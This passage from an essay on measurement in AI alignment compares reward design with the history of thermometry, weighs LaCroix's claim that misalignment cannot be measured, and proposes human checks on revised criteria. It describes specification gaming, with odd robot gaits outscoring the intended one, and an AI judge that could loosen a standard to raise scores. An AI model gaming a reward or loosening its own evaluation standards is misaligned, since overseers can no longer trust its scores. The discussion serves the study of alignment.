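Suppose 20 odd gaits all score higher than the one the designers want. In each round the search returns the highest scorer, and the designers change the measure to exclude it. After 19 rounds the search still returns an odd gait. In Fahrenheit's problem each round removed four fifths of the error, but here the result may not improve until the last round. The designers may need fewer rounds if one change excludes many gaits, as a requirement for an upright torso might, or more if a change lets in gaits that the old measure excluded.

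Finally, someone outside the loop must be able to reject a revision. RDA's judge made the standard stricter when it reworded the box-pushing subtask, but the same mechanism could loosen a standard and raise scores without any change in the robot's behavior. A simple precaution is to score old policies by the new wording and new policies by the old wording, then have a person review the policies whose rank changes most.

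That person also needs to be free to overrule the written criteria. Zhang and colleagues had two experienced evaluators compare 100 pairs of answers from RubricBench. The evaluators chose the preferred answer 92% of the time when they used rubrics written by experts, but only 61% of the time when they used rubrics written by a model. Human review therefore achieves little if the reviewers have to follow a bad rubric.

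A further difficulty would remain even if reward designers met all these conditions. Thermometry succeeded partly because physicists let the concept of temperature move away from what people had first cared about. Wind makes people feel colder without changing the temperature of the air, and nobody considers this a defect in thermometers. *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* argues that seismologists likewise had to set aside the values of the people affected by earthquakes and follow theoretical concerns to build their numerical scales.

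This is often a good trade for a science, but it may defeat the purpose of an objective, because a repeatable measure of some other property of the robot's gait is not a substitute for getting the gait the designers wanted. Tal has similar doubts about well-being questionnaires. Whether such a questionnaire measures the right thing is partly an ethical question, which a stable result does not settle. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* presents a more optimistic view of measuring behaviour, and applies Chang's account to experiments in which people divide money. But researchers in that field can refine their concept of fairness as they learn more, whereas a designer who refines a goal in this way may end up with a different robot.

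### Measuring alignment without a formal goal

LaCroix argues that for sufficiently complex goals nobody can measure degrees of misalignment, even in principle. A benchmark has to compare the system's objective with the true one, so its makers must already have formalised the true objective. But developers use an objective function as a proxy because they can't formalise the true objective. If they could reliably measure the gap between the proxy and the true objective, they could use that measure to design a better proxy. LaCroix allows that simple, well-specified tasks may be an exception.

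The same reasoning would have ruled out progress in thermometry. Regnault showed that some mercury thermometers were wrong, since they disagreed in the same bath and could not all be right. He did this before anyone had a definition of temperature that did not depend on a particular substance, which came in 1848, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute scale. By LaCroix's argument, nobody could have measured a mercury thermometer's error without such a definition.

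When two measures disagree, the size of the disagreement gives a minimum error for at least one of them. If two thermometers differ by 6 degrees, at least one is wrong by 3 degrees or more. If a score and a panel of people give opposite verdicts on 30% of a set of clips, at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more. Calculating this minimum doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts, as long as each clip has one.

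Agreement between two measures doesn't guarantee that either is right, because both could be wrong in the same way. To conclude that a system is aligned to within some margin, the designers have to assume that the measures would not have made the same mistakes. They can defend this assumption but not prove it. LaCroix's argument is therefore sound against anyone who promises to certify alignment without assumptions. It would rule out measuring misalignment altogether only if measurement had to start without presuppositions, and van Fraassen says no measurement ever has.

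The argument also assumes that a good measure of the goal could help to build a better objective. It often could, and iteration makes progress this way, but designers can have a useful measure that they are unable to turn into a reward. A person can judge 50 finished policies well without being able to supply a reward at each of a million time steps, and a check that works on finished policies may stop working once a system trains on it.

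A better reason for doubt is LaCroix's point that a system can be aligned with some people's goals and not with others'. The Earth has one shape, so Newton, Huygens and the Cassinis could converge on an answer. But a passenger and a cyclist could both revise their ideas of good driving for years, carefully and in good faith, and settle on different standards. There might then be no single correct verdict on a clip, and a disagreement between the two would not show that either was wrong. LaCroix would have developers ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what drawbacks. Comparing the two standards could show the passenger and the cyclist where they differ, but they would still have to negotiate how the car should drive.
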